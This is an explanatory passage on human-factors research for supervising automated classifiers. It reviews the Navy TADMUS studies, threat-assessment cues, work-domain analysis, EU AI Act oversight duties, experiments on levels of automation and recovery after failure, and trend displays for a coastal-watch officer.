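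Researchers examined 14 real incidents aboard Aegis cruisers and identified 183 decisions, of which 103 concerned what was going on and 80 what to do about it. They coded how the officers had reached each one. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87% of the information transactions in situation assessment involved feature matching, in which an officer compares what he sees with situations he has met before. Another 12% involved story generation, in which he constructs an explanation because the facts are incomplete or seem to conflict. Hutchins and colleagues give 13% for story generation, a difference of about one assessment in 103.

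The officers chose actions in much the same way, recognising a suitable response about 95% of the time and seldom comparing options. Only 20 of the 80 actions were meant to end the incident, and 14 were meant to obtain more information. The coastal watch officer's radio call could serve either purpose, since she can learn something about the vessel from a reply or the lack of one.

Designers have concluded from these figures that a display should present a case in a form an expert can recognise quickly, and should also help in the rarer cases where nothing familiar fits. The Navy then built a prototype display on that basis. But the percentages come from analysts' coding of only 14 incidents, and they describe how officers made judgments, not how accurate those judgments were. Feature matching is fast and usually works, but it can also lead an officer to mistake an airliner for an attacking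 aircraft.

### The errors officers made

The programme also measured how officers performed with the displays they already had. Hutchins and colleagues put six pairs of officers through four simulated scenarios in a mock-up of a cruiser's control room, with other naval personnel playing the supporting crew. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and contained 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention, plus background traffic. The researchers counted an error only if it could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14 errors (range 9 to 22), and the officers carried out about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required.

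Morrison and colleagues sort the characteristic errors into two groups. The first group comes from the limits of short-term memory:

- Officers confused or forgot track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example.
- They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or an approaching one as moving away.
- They attached past events, or their own ship's actions, to the wrong track.

The second group comes from bias. Officers kept their first assessment of a threat through a whole scenario, whatever new information arrived. They also judged a track on things that had little to do with it, such as old intelligence or the behaviour of similar tracks.

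Ten teams had made similar mistakes in earlier pilot sessions. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes one scenario in which team members repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number for an aircraft they had declared hostile, including in orders about it. Observers counted 148 errors across the sessions, and the largest category was losing the tactical picture, with 33 errors.

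Two of these errors are the rival explanations for the false report on the Vincennes. The crew may have misremembered the airliner's climb or looked up the wrong track number. The experiments don't settle which happened, but they show that experienced officers make both mistakes in a laboratory, so either could occur without the fear of combat. However, the scenarios were deliberately crowded and ambiguous, and the workload still put the officers under stress.

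Hutchins and colleagues trace the altitude error to displays that showed only the current altitude, as the readout on the Vincennes did. An officer had to remember that contact 7022 was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and subtract the present 10,000, perhaps while cycling through three or four contacts a minute. The researchers inferred this cause from the pattern of errors. Because every team used the same kind of display, the baseline could not show that a different display would have prevented the errors. It did give the designers a specific requirement, which was to list the direction and rate of change separately from the current value among the things an officer must know.

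### The cues behind a judgement of threat

A later series of studies asked which pieces of evidence officers use to judge whether an aircraft is dangerous. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), summarise interviews and experiments with US Navy personnel who had an average of three and a half years' experience of air defence at sea. The researchers found 18 cues, but an officer typically used only 6 to 13 of them on any one aircraft. Six carried the most weight, in this order:

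1. The country the aircraft probably came from
2. Its transponder signals
3. Intelligence reports
4. Altitude
5. Distance from a commercial air route
6. Radar emissions

The cue list counts a change, such as "climbing" or "increasing", as a form of altitude or speed information, alongside the figure itself.

The officers seemed to start from a guess about the aircraft's type, and did not weigh all the evidence before deciding what it was. The guess called up what the researchers named a template, a set of relevant cues with an expected range of values for each. An officer who thought the aircraft was an airliner checked different cues from one who suspected a military jet, though the two sets overlapped. The better the data fitted the template, the lower the threat rating.

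Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that officers switched templates when they saw conflicting data. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, the officers explained the data in a way that fit their original guess. Conflicting data could still change the threat rating, particularly when it involved one of the six leading cues. An officer who had identified an aircraft as an airliner might therefore rate it as more threatening without reconsidering the identification.

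This finding is directly relevant to automated labels, although the studies did not test any. If a label supplies the first guess, it may also determine which evidence the supervisor looks at afterwards. The coastal watch officer who reads "fishing" may check the vessel's speed and turns, which do suit a trawler. Most people don't associate submarine cables with fishing, so she may never check for the cable that makes this vessel important.

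The researchers turned their model into an algorithm that rated aircraft from the same cues. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, so the two sets shared about half of their variation. The algorithm's disagreement with the officers was within the range of their disagreement with one another. This shows that the model imitates officers reasonably well, but not whether the officers were right. A designer who wants to improve their judgement therefore has to decide which of their habits to support. Presenting the important cues first helps an officer work quickly, but a screen that presented only the cues in his template would leave out information he already tends to overlook.

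### Starting from the environment

Ecological interface design avoids some of this difficulty by having designers study the environment a person works in before they study the person. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990, following research on nuclear plants and other industrial systems at the Risø laboratory in Denmark. They reasoned that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that operators will have no procedure to follow in the ones they miss. The physical laws and other limits of the system still hold in those emergencies, and an interface that shows these limits lets operators reason from them.

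The analysis behind such an interface, work-domain analysis, describes a system at five levels. Moving down a level answers how the system achieves something, and moving up answers why a component is there. Lamoureux and Colbert applied this scheme to the submarine. One entry from each level gives the idea:

| Level | Example from the submarine |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the submarine safe |
| Values and priorities | Do not breach critical safety limits |
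| General functions | Rank contacts by the danger they pose |
| Processes | Compare a contact's range, bearing and speed with the submarine's depth and the water beneath it |
| Physical objects | Sonar, periscope, depth of water under the hull |

The analysts then looked for processes and functions with many links to the levels around them, reasoning that improving one of these would help in several ways at once. They derived 30 requirements from these links and from interviews with nine experts.

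In the coastal watch example, one relevant limit is the length of an anchor chain. A vessel with 200 metres of chain cannot drag its anchor across a cable that lies under 300 metres of water, whatever its crew intends. An experienced officer might never mention this, because she has never had a display that let her compare depth with chain length. The analysis would still identify the limit, along with the problem that AIS does not broadcast chain lengths.

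Goal-directed and cognitive task analysis are better where skilled people already do the job and most cases resemble earlier ones. They are quicker to apply to a particular role, and they reveal which cues matter under time pressure. Work-domain analysis is better where rare, unfamiliar events would do the most harm, where current practice is mostly a way of coping with old equipment, or where the system has no predecessor. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements for First-of-A-Kind Systems* describes a method derived from Rasmussen's, for new types of process plant that had no close equivalent to study.

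Officers have watched vessels for generations, and their knowledge is worth collecting, but few have spent years supervising a classifier and checking its labels. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, faced the same problem when they studied the future supervisors of unmanned vehicles, who did not yet exist. They interviewed 27 experts on present-day vehicles in four groups, using the results from each group to prepare for the next. The experts described the core tasks, which would still need doing, and then said which ones they expected automation to take over.

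Work-domain analysis handles physical limits well but intentions badly. The length of a chain, for example, shows what a crew could do but not what they intend to do. In practice, the analysis also tends to include existing equipment, even though it is supposed to be independent of it. Lamoureux and Colbert set out to describe the submarine task independently of the current system, yet their list of physical objects includes the current console's trackball, function keys and cascading menus. They acknowledge that their requirements lean towards the way present operators work.

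### What the law requires

Some supervisors must also be able to do certain things because the law says so. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to that oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
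- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A designer still has to work out what information each of these abilities requires. To interpret "fishing" correctly, the watch officer has to know that the label names an activity and that the classifier infers it from speed. To override the label sensibly, she needs to see what the vessel is doing. Article 14 does not explicitly require an interface to show how a case is changing, so a provider could argue that a label, a good manual and a stop button are enough when the risk is low. Goal-directed task analysis is one way to test that argument.

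The requirements do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list does not name vessel classification as such, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

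The nearest equivalent for American weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

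The directive thus requires feedback about the weapon system but doesn't specify what the operator should see of the target. A console could report its own status perfectly and still show a descending Tornado only as an incoming missile. The broader clause on human judgement arguably requires more, but it doesn't specify what. Article 14 goes further in one respect, because it mentions automation bias and requires that the overseer be able to reject an individual output. Neither text would have required the Vincennes's screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing.

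### How the analysis goes wrong

The most common mistake is to list the available data and treat that list as the requirements. This is easy to do because available data already have names, formats and someone who can supply them. AIS provides a vessel's destination, draught and dimensions, and a designer can easily put all three on the screen. The cable's route may belong to a private company, and the designer would have to ask for it. The readout on the Vincennes was a list of available data, which gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending.

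Cook and Smallman found that organisations in many fields keep old displays even when these suit the users' tasks poorly, partly because people have mistaken intuitions about which formats work. They therefore asked their experts what they expected automation to do rather than which displays they liked. An expert's account of a hard case is good evidence of what he needed to know, but he may prefer a screen only because it is familiar.

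Budgets and schedules have the same effect. The Canadian study began because the navy was replacing consoles it could no longer maintain, and the new ones would have about 10% more screen area. The analysts were to help the navy judge proposals for using the extra space. That was a realistic starting point, but it left out the question of what the rest of the screen should show.

An analysis can also be too general to be useful. One entry in the submarine study is "Maintain situation awareness", which describes the whole job, so a designer can't work out from it what to display. A more specific entry would be "Whether the vessel will reach the cable in the next 20 minutes". This can be calculated and displayed, and a supervisor's answer to it can be checked.

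## Deciding how much of the classification to automate

Once a designer knows what the supervisor needs to see, the next decision is how much of the labelling to give to the machine. For the vessel slowing down near the cable, there are four main options:

| What the machine does | Example | What happens if the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights evidence | It marks the loss of speed and the nearby cable | The vessel stays unlabelled |
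| Proposes a label | It suggests "fishing" and waits for her to accept | The vessel stays unlabelled |
| Assigns a label unless overruled | It labels the vessel "fishing" | The label stands |
| Assigns a label and acts on it | It labels the vessel "fishing" and removes it from her watch list | The label stands and nobody watches the vessel |

The degree of automation rises with each row. The biggest practical change comes between the second and third rows, where the officer's silence starts to count as agreement. Under the first two options, she can see that a vessel she has overlooked still needs a decision, but under the last two it looks the same as one she has checked.

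Researchers usually compare such arrangements by letting people work with the automation for a while and then making it fail. They measure routine performance while the automation works and return-to-manual performance after it fails. More automation tends to improve routine performance, but researchers disagree about how much it harms return-to-manual performance, and whether the harm found among students in laboratories also occurs among professionals.

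### Taking part in the decision

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules its developers wrote. Some people decided for themselves, some left the decision to the program, and others shared it with the program. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone.

People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had been deciding all along. Their situation awareness had also been lower, but only at the level of comprehension. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others did but understood less of what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. If the same thing happens in a coastal watch, an officer who only accepts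 labels might correctly report that a vessel is moving at 3 knots without noticing that this speed is unusual for that location.

In a second experiment, Kaber and Endsley asked 30 students to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They created ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the student, the computer or both. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out for a minute, three times. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the students questions about it.

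The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They recovered worst from failures when they had been able to use the automation to line up targets in advance, apparently because they were thinking about future boxes and missed what was happening at that moment. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the fuller account of the experiment, adds that people and computers generating options together did significantly worse than either did alone, so sharing a function is not automatically a safe compromise.

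The result for situation awareness was the opposite of the one in 1995. Comprehension was better when the computer selected the option or shared in selecting it. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students having too little time to take in the situation when they had to plan, monitor and choose for themselves. Both results could hold, since making a decision forces people to think about the evidence but leaves less time to look at everything else. Labelling vessels herself might help a watch officer understand them when there are three but hinder her when there are sixty. However, thirty students is a small sample for comparing ten levels, and boxes on a screen, unlike vessels, have no intentions or history to understand.

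### Classifying contacts from a submarine

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied a task much closer to the watch officer's. Their participants, mostly students, act as a submarine crew member who watches nearby contacts on a display, classifies them from their location and heading over time, marks the point at which each will come closest, and decides when the submarine should dive. Participants therefore have to watch how a contact behaves before they can classify it.

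Stephanie Chen, Troy Visser, Samuel Huf and Shayne Loft reported three experiments with this task in 2017. Their automation gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to the participants, much like the first option in the table. When it ran all the time, people performed better and reported less workload than people without it, but their situation awareness fell. Participants who could switch it on and off as they liked benefited less and still lost awareness. When the computer switched it on as the task became busy and off as it became quiet, people lost awareness without any improvement in performance or workload.

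None of these arrangements made people significantly worse at taking over when the automation stopped, but all of them made people worse at a non-automated task that used the same kind of information. A plausible reason is that people learn things from working out one answer by hand that they need for another. For example, someone who has followed a contact's heading to classify it already knows something about whether it is getting dangerously close. Designers can easily overlook this decline because it occurs in a part of the job they did not automate.

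In two experiments published in 2020, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues compared no automation, automation that organised the information, and automation that also recommended decisions. Late in the session, the automation either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People who received recommendations performed better and had less workload than those who received only organised information. They also lost no more awareness and recovered no worse, although the usual theory predicts that they would have the most trouble coping. Both kinds of automation harmed performance about equally on the task left to the participants.

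So in this task, proposing a label worked at least as well as highlighting evidence. Letting the automation act by itself was more harmful. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore et al., 2022) compared recommended actions with actions that the automation carried out. Late in the task, the automation recommended a wrong class to some participants and applied a wrong class for others.

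Before the failure, automatic action lowered workload and, unlike recommendations, did not harm the task that people still did by hand. But people who had automatic action were less likely to notice the failure than those who received recommendations. Just after the failure, they also classified less accurately than people who had never had automation. Once they knew they had to work manually, they did about as well as everyone else.

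The difficulty was therefore noticing the wrong label. SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, similarly divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding the system's state. Having to accept each recommendation at least makes a person look at it. If the software applies the labels itself, the person has no set time to look, so the display has to prompt them.

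These experiments resemble the watch officer's job more closely than most, but their participants had hours of experience with the task, and she may have years. That experience might help her notice an odd label sooner, but she might also have seen so many correct labels that she no longer checks them.

### Recovery in simulated air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest recent figures on recovery. The researchers trained 204 students to manage a simulated sector of airspace and find pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. After a manual practice session, the students worked through three half-hour scenarios, half of the students with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one.

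The lower-degree automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Only some of these pairs would conflict, so the student had to judge how far apart the aircraft would pass and, if necessary, move one up 1,000 feet. The higher-degree automation found the conflicts and changed an aircraft's altitude without asking. Each version dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six. In those six, the lower version highlighted nothing and the higher version changed no altitudes, so students in both groups had to notice the conflict themselves.

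Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation. At 510 knots, a speed used in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, or a third of the required separation. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14). The average delay includes only the conflicts that students resolved, since the others have no response time.

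However, students who used the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely. They also tended to report more workload, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They trusted their automation much less than the other group trusted theirs, even though the two versions were equally reliable.

The researchers paused the simulation every three minutes to ask students about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. For fatigue, they were 1.40 times less likely. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, rising workload had this effect in both, but rising fatigue had it only among students with the lower degree of automation. Giving a supervisor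 more to do may help her stay involved, but she will miss more if it overloads her.

The comparison supports only limited conclusions. The higher version found the conflicts, chose a response and carried it out, while the lower one only pointed out possible conflicts. The experiment therefore compared the first and last of the watch officer's four options, but most organisations will be choosing between the middle two. Griffiths and colleagues also did not measure situation awareness, so they cannot say whether a poorer understanding of the traffic caused the delay.

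The failure rate was also unusually high. The students knew from experience that one conflict in five would need their attention, but a supervisor whose classifier errs once in a hundred cases has much less reason to look. The failures also followed no pattern the students could learn, whereas an officer may discover that her classifier does badly with small boats or in crowded harbours and watch those cases more closely.

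### Acting unless overruled

Management by exception, in which the automation proceeds unless the operator intervenes, is attractive when cases arrive faster than people can approve them. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested it as the highest of four levels of decision support, in a simulation where one person supervised four armed unmanned aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time.

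Management by exception did best on several measures, but it also led to the most incidents in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake. An organisation that judged the arrangements by their overall scores would still have chosen it.

Performance was worst at an intermediate level of automation, where the computer predicted periods of overload and suggested ways to relieve them. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the way the software displayed its predictions, which led people to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four aircraft and left them overwhelmed. A designer who chose that level to keep the human involved would have seen poor performance, more because of the display than because of the division of labour.

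A flight simulation described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) is more favourable to partial automation. The computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots who shared the work this way responded faster in a separate monitoring task than pilots with full automation, and flew more accurately than pilots who did everything by hand. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot on grounds of performance. That does not address the worry raised by the Patriot shootdowns, where crews had the final decision but little to base it on except the machine's identification.

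### Eighteen experiments together

Individual experiments of this kind are usually small, and their results conflict. In 2014 Onnasch led a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the result as a trade-off. As automation takes over more of the task, people and machines together perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

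Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from +1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
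|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these findings. The evidence on recovery comes from half as many experiments, five of which found worse recovery. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The method is also coarse, because it ranked two conditions differently only if the difference between them was statistically significant. A large effect therefore counted the same as one that was barely significant, and a real effect in a small experiment could be counted as no effect.

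Designers have paid most attention to a further analysis of six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. The average for return-to-manual performance was −0.90, almost a perfect reversal. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation crosses this boundary, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. Judging from the results listed for each experiment, however, only two of the six seem to have contributed to the average. The boundary makes sense and fits the later submarine results, but the −0.90 makes the evidence look more certain than it is.

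With a classifier, it is also hard to tell where classifying ends and choosing an action begins, because a label that removes a vessel from the watch list, or leads straight to a missile launch, largely determines the action.

The researchers looked for signs that better displays had reduced the trade-off and found none, but they were reluctant to conclude from so few experiments that displays make no difference. According to a more optimistic lecture published by NASA, transparency can reduce the problems that follow a failure.

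### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent about twenty years on simulator studies of process control, doubt that any of this helps control room designers. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that the military personnel in one of those four were working outside their specialty.

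Those four experiments give the trade-off little support. In the one with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation showed no effect on any measure. Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation, but that experiment produced no result on recovery. The two experiments with military personnel found no loss of awareness, and in one of them more automation made routine performance worse. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the trade-off applies to simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

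Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of the plant. A computerised procedure system gave them one of three degrees of support, or none. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the predicted trade-off. Workload did not change, and neither did performance when something failed.

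Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, while the automation went on supporting the crew.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which measurements were important, and a well-trained operator could answer that without knowing their current values.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and the paper gave this too little weight.
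- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

The objection about the valve is the most serious one for a classifier's designer. The experiment with the nuclear crews tested their response to a failed valve, which resembles a correctly labelled vessel heading for a cable. It did not test a failure of the procedure system, which would resemble a vessel with the wrong label. More automation could easily give the officer more time to notice what a correctly labelled vessel is doing, yet make a wrong label harder to notice.

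Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Many real failures begin in the sensors or equipment on which the automation depends, and the automation then works as designed but with bad information. The Tornado's transponder, for example, probably lost power, and the Patriot software correctly applied its criteria to an aircraft that did not answer. This is a fair point about accidents, but the valve case still does not test what happens when the procedure system misleads its users.

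The objection about awareness is also strong. The crew of the Vincennes knew that altitude mattered, but that is different from knowing whether an aircraft is climbing. The crews' own reports deserve some weight, since experienced operators often know when they are losing track. But people can be wrong about this, and Jamieson and Skraaning had reason to prefer what they could measure.

Neither side has shown what happens when a reliable classifier gives its professional supervisors a wrong label. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Until someone tests this, it seems reasonable to treat the trade-off as a real risk whose size among experts is unknown. One disputed experiment and a handful of null results are not enough to assume that expertise removes the trade-off.

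### Making the choice

The experiments do not support a general rule such as "choose a medium level". The submarine participants did better when the automation recommended a decision than when it only organised the evidence, but the operators with four unmanned aircraft did worst at an intermediate level. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a report for the FAA on airlines that wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies and later abandoned them, because pilots switch parts of the autopilot on and off in combinations that do not fit a single scale.

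It is more useful to weigh the benefit of one additional step of automation against the loss it could add. Let *p* be the share of labels that are wrong, *B* the benefit of the step when a label is right, and *C* the additional loss when a label is wrong. The step is worth taking if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*. If one label in five is wrong, this means *C* must be less than four times *B*. If one in 100 is wrong, *C* must be less than 99 times *B*.

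Reliable classifiers are therefore often good candidates for more automation. But *C* depends on whether the supervisor notices the error, and people are worse at noticing rare failures. An estimate of *C* from an experiment in which the automation failed every few minutes will be too low for a system that fails once a week.

Suppose the watch officer spends 10 seconds accepting each proposed label, and her organisation wants to let labels stand unless she overrules them. One label in 100 is wrong. She would catch 60% of wrong labels if she had to accept each label and 40% if labels stood by default. (These percentages are invented, and getting real ones requires a test.) Over 500 vessels, five labels would be wrong. Under the new arrangement, she would miss three of them instead of two and save about 83 minutes.

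Whether saving 83 minutes is worth missing a vessel depends on which vessel the officer misses. Hardly anyone would spend that long to correct a yacht labelled as a fishing boat in open water, but the saving is trivial compared with missing a vessel that is slowing down near the cable. The organisation can therefore let labels stand in open water and require the officer to accept them within a few miles of a cable. Because a rule based on place doesn't change, she can learn it and know what she has to do. The submarine experiments give some reason to be wary of automation that switches itself on and off as the workload changes, since it reduced people's awareness without any benefit.

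An organisation needs to decide separately whether a label can hide a vessel from the watch list. It may reasonably let the software label a vessel "fishing" by default and still keep the vessel visible. Default labelling saves the officer work, but hiding the vessel removes the evidence she would need to discover that the label was wrong.

When labels need her approval, she needs enough time to disagree with them. If 300 vessels an hour arrive for approval, she has 12 seconds for each and no extra time for the difficult ones. Her organisation would then have the third option in practice while believing it had the second. It would do better to openly let the harmless labels stand without her review and give her five minutes for each of the few that could matter.

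### Classifying some cases unaided

Supervisors could also classify some cases without the automation. The software hides its label until the officer has examined the track and made her own decision. This might preserve her skill, and it gives her regular practice in looking at behaviour before seeing a label.

The most direct evidence in favour comes from an experiment published in 1996 by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. Participants flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally failed. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing the failures. Some participants then took over the engine task for 10 minutes before handing it back. Afterwards, they noticed significantly more failures than participants whose automation had run without a break.

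This is encouraging because ten minutes is a short time. But the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it doesn't show how long the benefit would last or how often a coastguard officer would have to repeat the exercise. It also gave the whole task back to the person for a single block of time. Hiding the label on one vessel in twenty, scattered through a shift, might work better or worse.

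Other results suggest less benefit from manual practice. Before their main experiment, Griffiths and colleagues had every student spend an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft without automation. An earlier study by the same group used the same higher-degree automation but did not include this practice. Students in the two studies were about equally fast and accurate at dealing with conflicts that the automation missed. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not assign people to have the practice or go without it. Judging isolated pairs for 3.5 seconds each also may not teach anyone to monitor a whole sector.

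Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, alternated automated and manual periods in a control task. The pattern of alternation mainly affected workload and performance on a side task. Situation awareness depended more on the level of automation during the automated periods. If that carries over to classification, having the officer classify a few cases unaided will not make up for leaving them with nothing to do the rest of the time.

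Classifying vessels unaided also takes time. An officer who handles 200 vessels a shift and classifies one in 20 unaided, at two minutes each, spends 20 minutes on it. The air traffic results suggest that if this raises her workload above its usual level, she could miss more of the classifier's mistakes on other vessels. She may also make mistakes while the label is hidden, so the software should still warn her about a vessel that could soon do harm. Using recorded tracks avoids that danger, although officers may take them less seriously than live ones.

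There will usually be too few of these cases to show how often the classifier is wrong. If it mislabels one case in 100, the officer's ten unaided cases will include a classifier error in only about one shift in ten. If she makes a mistake in one case in 20, her errors will account for about five of every six disagreements. It would be a mistake to treat each disagreement as a fault in the software, or to tell her that she was wrong because the software disagreed, which would train her to give way to it when she ought to object. She can learn from the exercise only if somebody finds out what the vessel was really doing, from its later track, a radio call or a patrol boat's report.

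## Displaying behaviour and trends

However an organisation divides the labelling between software and people, the watch officer can question a label only if she can see what the vessel has been doing. A designer can show her this in five common ways, each of which leaves something for her to find out:

| Display | What it shows of the slowing vessel | What the officer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
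| Current value | "3.0 knots" | Whether the speed is changing |
| Direction arrow | A downward arrow beside the speed | How fast the speed is falling, and since when |
| History plot | A line falling from 8 knots to 3 over 20 minutes | Where the vessel is |
| Path on a map | A trail that bends towards the cable | The exact speeds |
| Position against a limit | The cable, with the distance and time left | Why the vessel is heading there |

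The arrow is small enough to fit beside every vessel in a long list, but it omits detail. A vessel slowing by a quarter of a knot per minute gets the same arrow as one that has just lost all power. "Down 5 knots in 20 minutes" takes up more room but also gives the size and duration of the change. A history plot also shows the shape of the change. A steady decline, a sudden drop and a series of stops and starts can all end at 3 knots, and an experienced officer would probably interpret them differently.

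A path on a map can show speed as well as course if the software marks the vessel's position at equal time intervals. Dots one minute apart are about 250 metres apart at 8 knots and 90 metres apart at 3 knots, so they get closer together as a vessel slows. A plain line would show the turn towards the cable but not the slowdown.

Known limits help the officer interpret the other measurements. A vessel's speed of 3 knots matters more when the officer can also see that the vessel is one nautical mile from a cable and will reach it in 20 minutes. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), which covers the control rooms of the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, recommends making such background information easy to tell apart from live data. In its example, live readings are bright green and the operating context behind them is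 pale grey.

The designer also has to decide how much history to show. If the officer's plot covered only the last 10 minutes, she would see the vessel slow from 5.5 knots to 3, with no sign that it had been doing 8. A 40-minute plot would show the whole slowdown and the 20 minutes before it, so she could compare the two.

Other jobs need a longer record. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review of experimental displays, describes an intensive care display that looks like a clock and shows 12 hours of readings. Sixteen nurses used this display and a bar version to decide which of two patients needed attention first. They decided faster and more accurately than with a commercial monitor and four infusion pumps. The new displays also combined data from separate machines, so the history may not explain the improvement. Nine of the nurses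 said they preferred the conventional equipment.

On the clock display, new readings overwrite old ones after 12 hours, which puts the newest reading next to one that is almost 12 hours old. Hill and colleagues noticed a similar problem in Fermilab's existing control system, which often plots new data over old without showing when each reading arrived. They suggest showing how old the readings are, for example by fading the older ones.

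### Status displays and command displays

All five elements in the table describe the situation and leave the response to the officer. Human-factors researchers call this a status display. A command display instead gives an instruction, such as "call this vessel", without the reasons for it. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite research by Andre and Wickens in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with a status display than with a command display.

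Andre and Wickens attributed the difference to the order in which people have to think. To check a command, a person must reason backwards from the response to the situation that might justify it. An officer who reads "call this vessel" has to work out whether the cause is the speed, the cable or a gap in the data. She has to reason in a similar way when the system shows only a label.

Commands let operators act quickly. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners issue instructions to climb or descend because pilots may have only seconds to react. A command display makes sense when delay is more dangerous than an occasional wrong instruction. The watch officer has 20 minutes before the vessel reaches the cable, enough time to look at the vessel's track.

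Designers can also combine the two. Hutchins and colleagues describe a "response manager" that the US Navy developed for ships' officers. It shows bars along a distance scale. Each bar is labelled with an action, such as issuing a warning, and its ends mark the earliest and latest points at which the action would be effective. A moving pointer marks the aircraft's current distance, and colours distinguish the actions already taken from those still to do. The officer can see what her orders require and why it is due now.

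The researchers added it because most errors in their earlier tests were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures. They wanted to remind officers of these actions without creating a "checklist mentality". For the coastal watch, a bar labelled "send patrol boat" could end at the last moment the boat could leave and still reach the cable before the vessel. If the boat needs 24 minutes and the vessel needs 20, the officer would see that this moment passed four minutes ago.

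### The US Navy's decision support system

The response manager was part of a larger prototype from TADMUS, the Navy's research programme on decisions under stress. The prototype was meant to help a captain and a tactical action officer defend a single ship against aircraft in crowded coastal waters, where many contacts are hard to interpret. Morrison and colleagues decided that it should mostly take data the ship already had and replace numbers with pictures wherever this helped, without filtering the data heavily or making the officers' decisions. The second version used two touch screens with the windows side by side, so that no window could cover another.

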